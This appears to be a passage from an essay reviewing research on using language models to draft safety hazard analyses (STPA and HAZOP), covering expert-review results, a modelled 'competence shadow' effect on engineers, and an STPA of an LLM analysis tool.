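The value of expert review depends on how strict the experts are. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's braking system. People familiar with STPA rated 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the loss scenarios as both correct and useful.

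The scenarios make the 98% success rate look much less impressive. The researchers took their material from the STPA handbook, and their instructions to the model included hazards from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect data and a nuclear plant that releases dangerous materials. The model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these other hazards. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by arguing that a scenario can be valid without being linked to a particular command, but this does not explain how a satellite hazard is relevant to an aircraft's brakes. If these 22 were counted as failures, the success rate would be 27 out of 50, or 54%.

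The same study also shows a more promising use of the model. The researchers asked it which hazards could lead to which losses and compared its answers with the handbook's. In a radiation therapy example, the model linked the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to the physical injury of a non-patient, a link missing from the handbook. Checking an experts' table for such gaps is a small task that people find tedious, and the experts can quickly verify each suggestion.

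In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draft a HAZOP of a portable system for producing drinking water. They guided the model through several steps and gave it examples of good entries. Experts on the system then reviewed the draft for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Coverage is the most important of these and the hardest to judge, because the reviewer has to think of hazards that are missing from the draft.

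Language models can produce hazard analyses faster than engineers can check them. The method in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. An engineer who spends two minutes on each row will need nearly seven hours to check them, plus time to look for anything missing. Few real industrial HAZOPs are available to test against, so Liang and Sin relied on comparisons between models and on experts' opinions. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, recommends dividing the work into stages with a human check at each one, because the output of a single request to "list hazards" is hard to trace and review.

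### Reviewing a draft or writing one first

In Siddique's theory of the "competence shadow", experts who begin with an AI's draft start to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. Their managers may also give them less time because the draft took only minutes. For a robot that looks after elderly people, the draft might concentrate on collisions and mechanical faults. An expert might then check these carefully and never ask how a person with dementia would respond to the robot's warning signal.

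He puts numbers on this. An expert working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and an AI working alone finds 65%. After reading the AI's draft, the expert retains only a fraction of her ability to find the hazards it missed:

0.8 (thinking in the draft's categories) × 0.3 (time left for new hazards) × 0.7 (confidence in her own findings) = 0.168

If her managers also cut her time by 40%, the fraction falls to 0.168 × 0.6 = 0.101. Together, the AI and the expert then find:

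0.65 + 0.35 × 0.101 × 0.85 = 0.68

They find 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% for the expert alone. If the expert instead writes her own list and then asks the AI to look for gaps, Siddique's formula gives 90%.

Siddique makes clear that none of these inputs was measured in safety engineering. He states that starting with the AI's draft does no harm if the AI alone finds at least 74% of the hazards, but his formula gives about 84%. He also says that time pressure affects even an expert who writes her list first, but he leaves it out of the formula for that case. The table includes time pressure there, and the 67% is a recalculation, not Siddique's figure.

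| Order of work | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes a draft and the expert reviews it | 70% | 68% |
| The expert writes a list and the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

With these inputs, the order of work matters a great deal when experts have enough time, and hardly at all when managers cut that time. A company that tells its engineers to write their own list first, but gives them three days instead of five, might gain nothing. Siddique expects that managers would cut less time if people did the analysis independently. That is possible, but he has no data on this either. The model also leaves out the time experts spend on wrong entries. If most of an AI's scenarios are invalid, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, experts may have even less time for new hazards than Siddique assumes.

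The best measured evidence for the theory comes from other professions. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, who performed 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The doctors in Pakistan also did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. A direct test would give safety engineers the same system and amount of time, ask half of them to start with an AI's draft, and compare the hazards the two groups find. Siddique calls for experiments like this.

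### An analysis tool analysed with STPA

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own analysis tool. Its controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer. The model works from written principles for carrying out the analysis. The hazards they found include a change to these principles between two runs, a report emailed before its errors are fixed, and a description of the system altered to steer the result.

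They turned the hazards into rules and built many of these rules into the software. The tool records every request to the model. It rejects safety requirements that contain vague words such as "timely", which has the same weakness as "promptly" in the invented instructions for the sepsis alert. If the checks find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer gives a written reason. An engineer with a deadline could still type "reviewed, fine", so the company would need to check these reasons from time to time.

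The clearest measured result is that the model scored higher when it was given task-specific principles for carrying out an analysis. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard or sounding too certain, and scored each response from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 principles specific to the task. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and the test measures how carefully the model answers rather than how many hazards it finds.

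When two strong models analysed the tool, their output included all eight rules that the researchers had derived for governing it. This is weak evidence that the models worked out the rules, because their instructions already contained them. But the models did not simply copy their instructions. Weaker models given the same instructions hardly ever mentioned the rules when they analysed ordinary hardware. When weaker models analysed the tool without any instructions, they also mentioned an average of 4.7 of the eight rules, compared with 3.0 with the full instructions.

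The researchers counted the rules with software that searches for keywords, which tends to reward long answers. They tested this by describing the tool in 66 words and then in 490, without adding any components. The models' output covered four of the eight rules with the short description and all eight with the long one. In an earlier experiment, fuller instructions also seemed to improve the count, but the researchers report that the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

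The number of hazards found also depends heavily on the model. For three ordinary systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. Some models gave very consistent results. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 128 unsafe control actions in each of three analyses of the tool. But consistent results can still be incomplete, because a model can miss the same hazard every time.

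No safety engineers independently analysed the same systems, and Tetteh and colleagues consider this the most important gap in their evidence. Without an expert's list, we can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4's 183 entries include important hazards that GPT-4o missed or mostly describe the same hazards in more detail. An engineer who analysed the infusion pump before seeing either model's output could answer much of that question.
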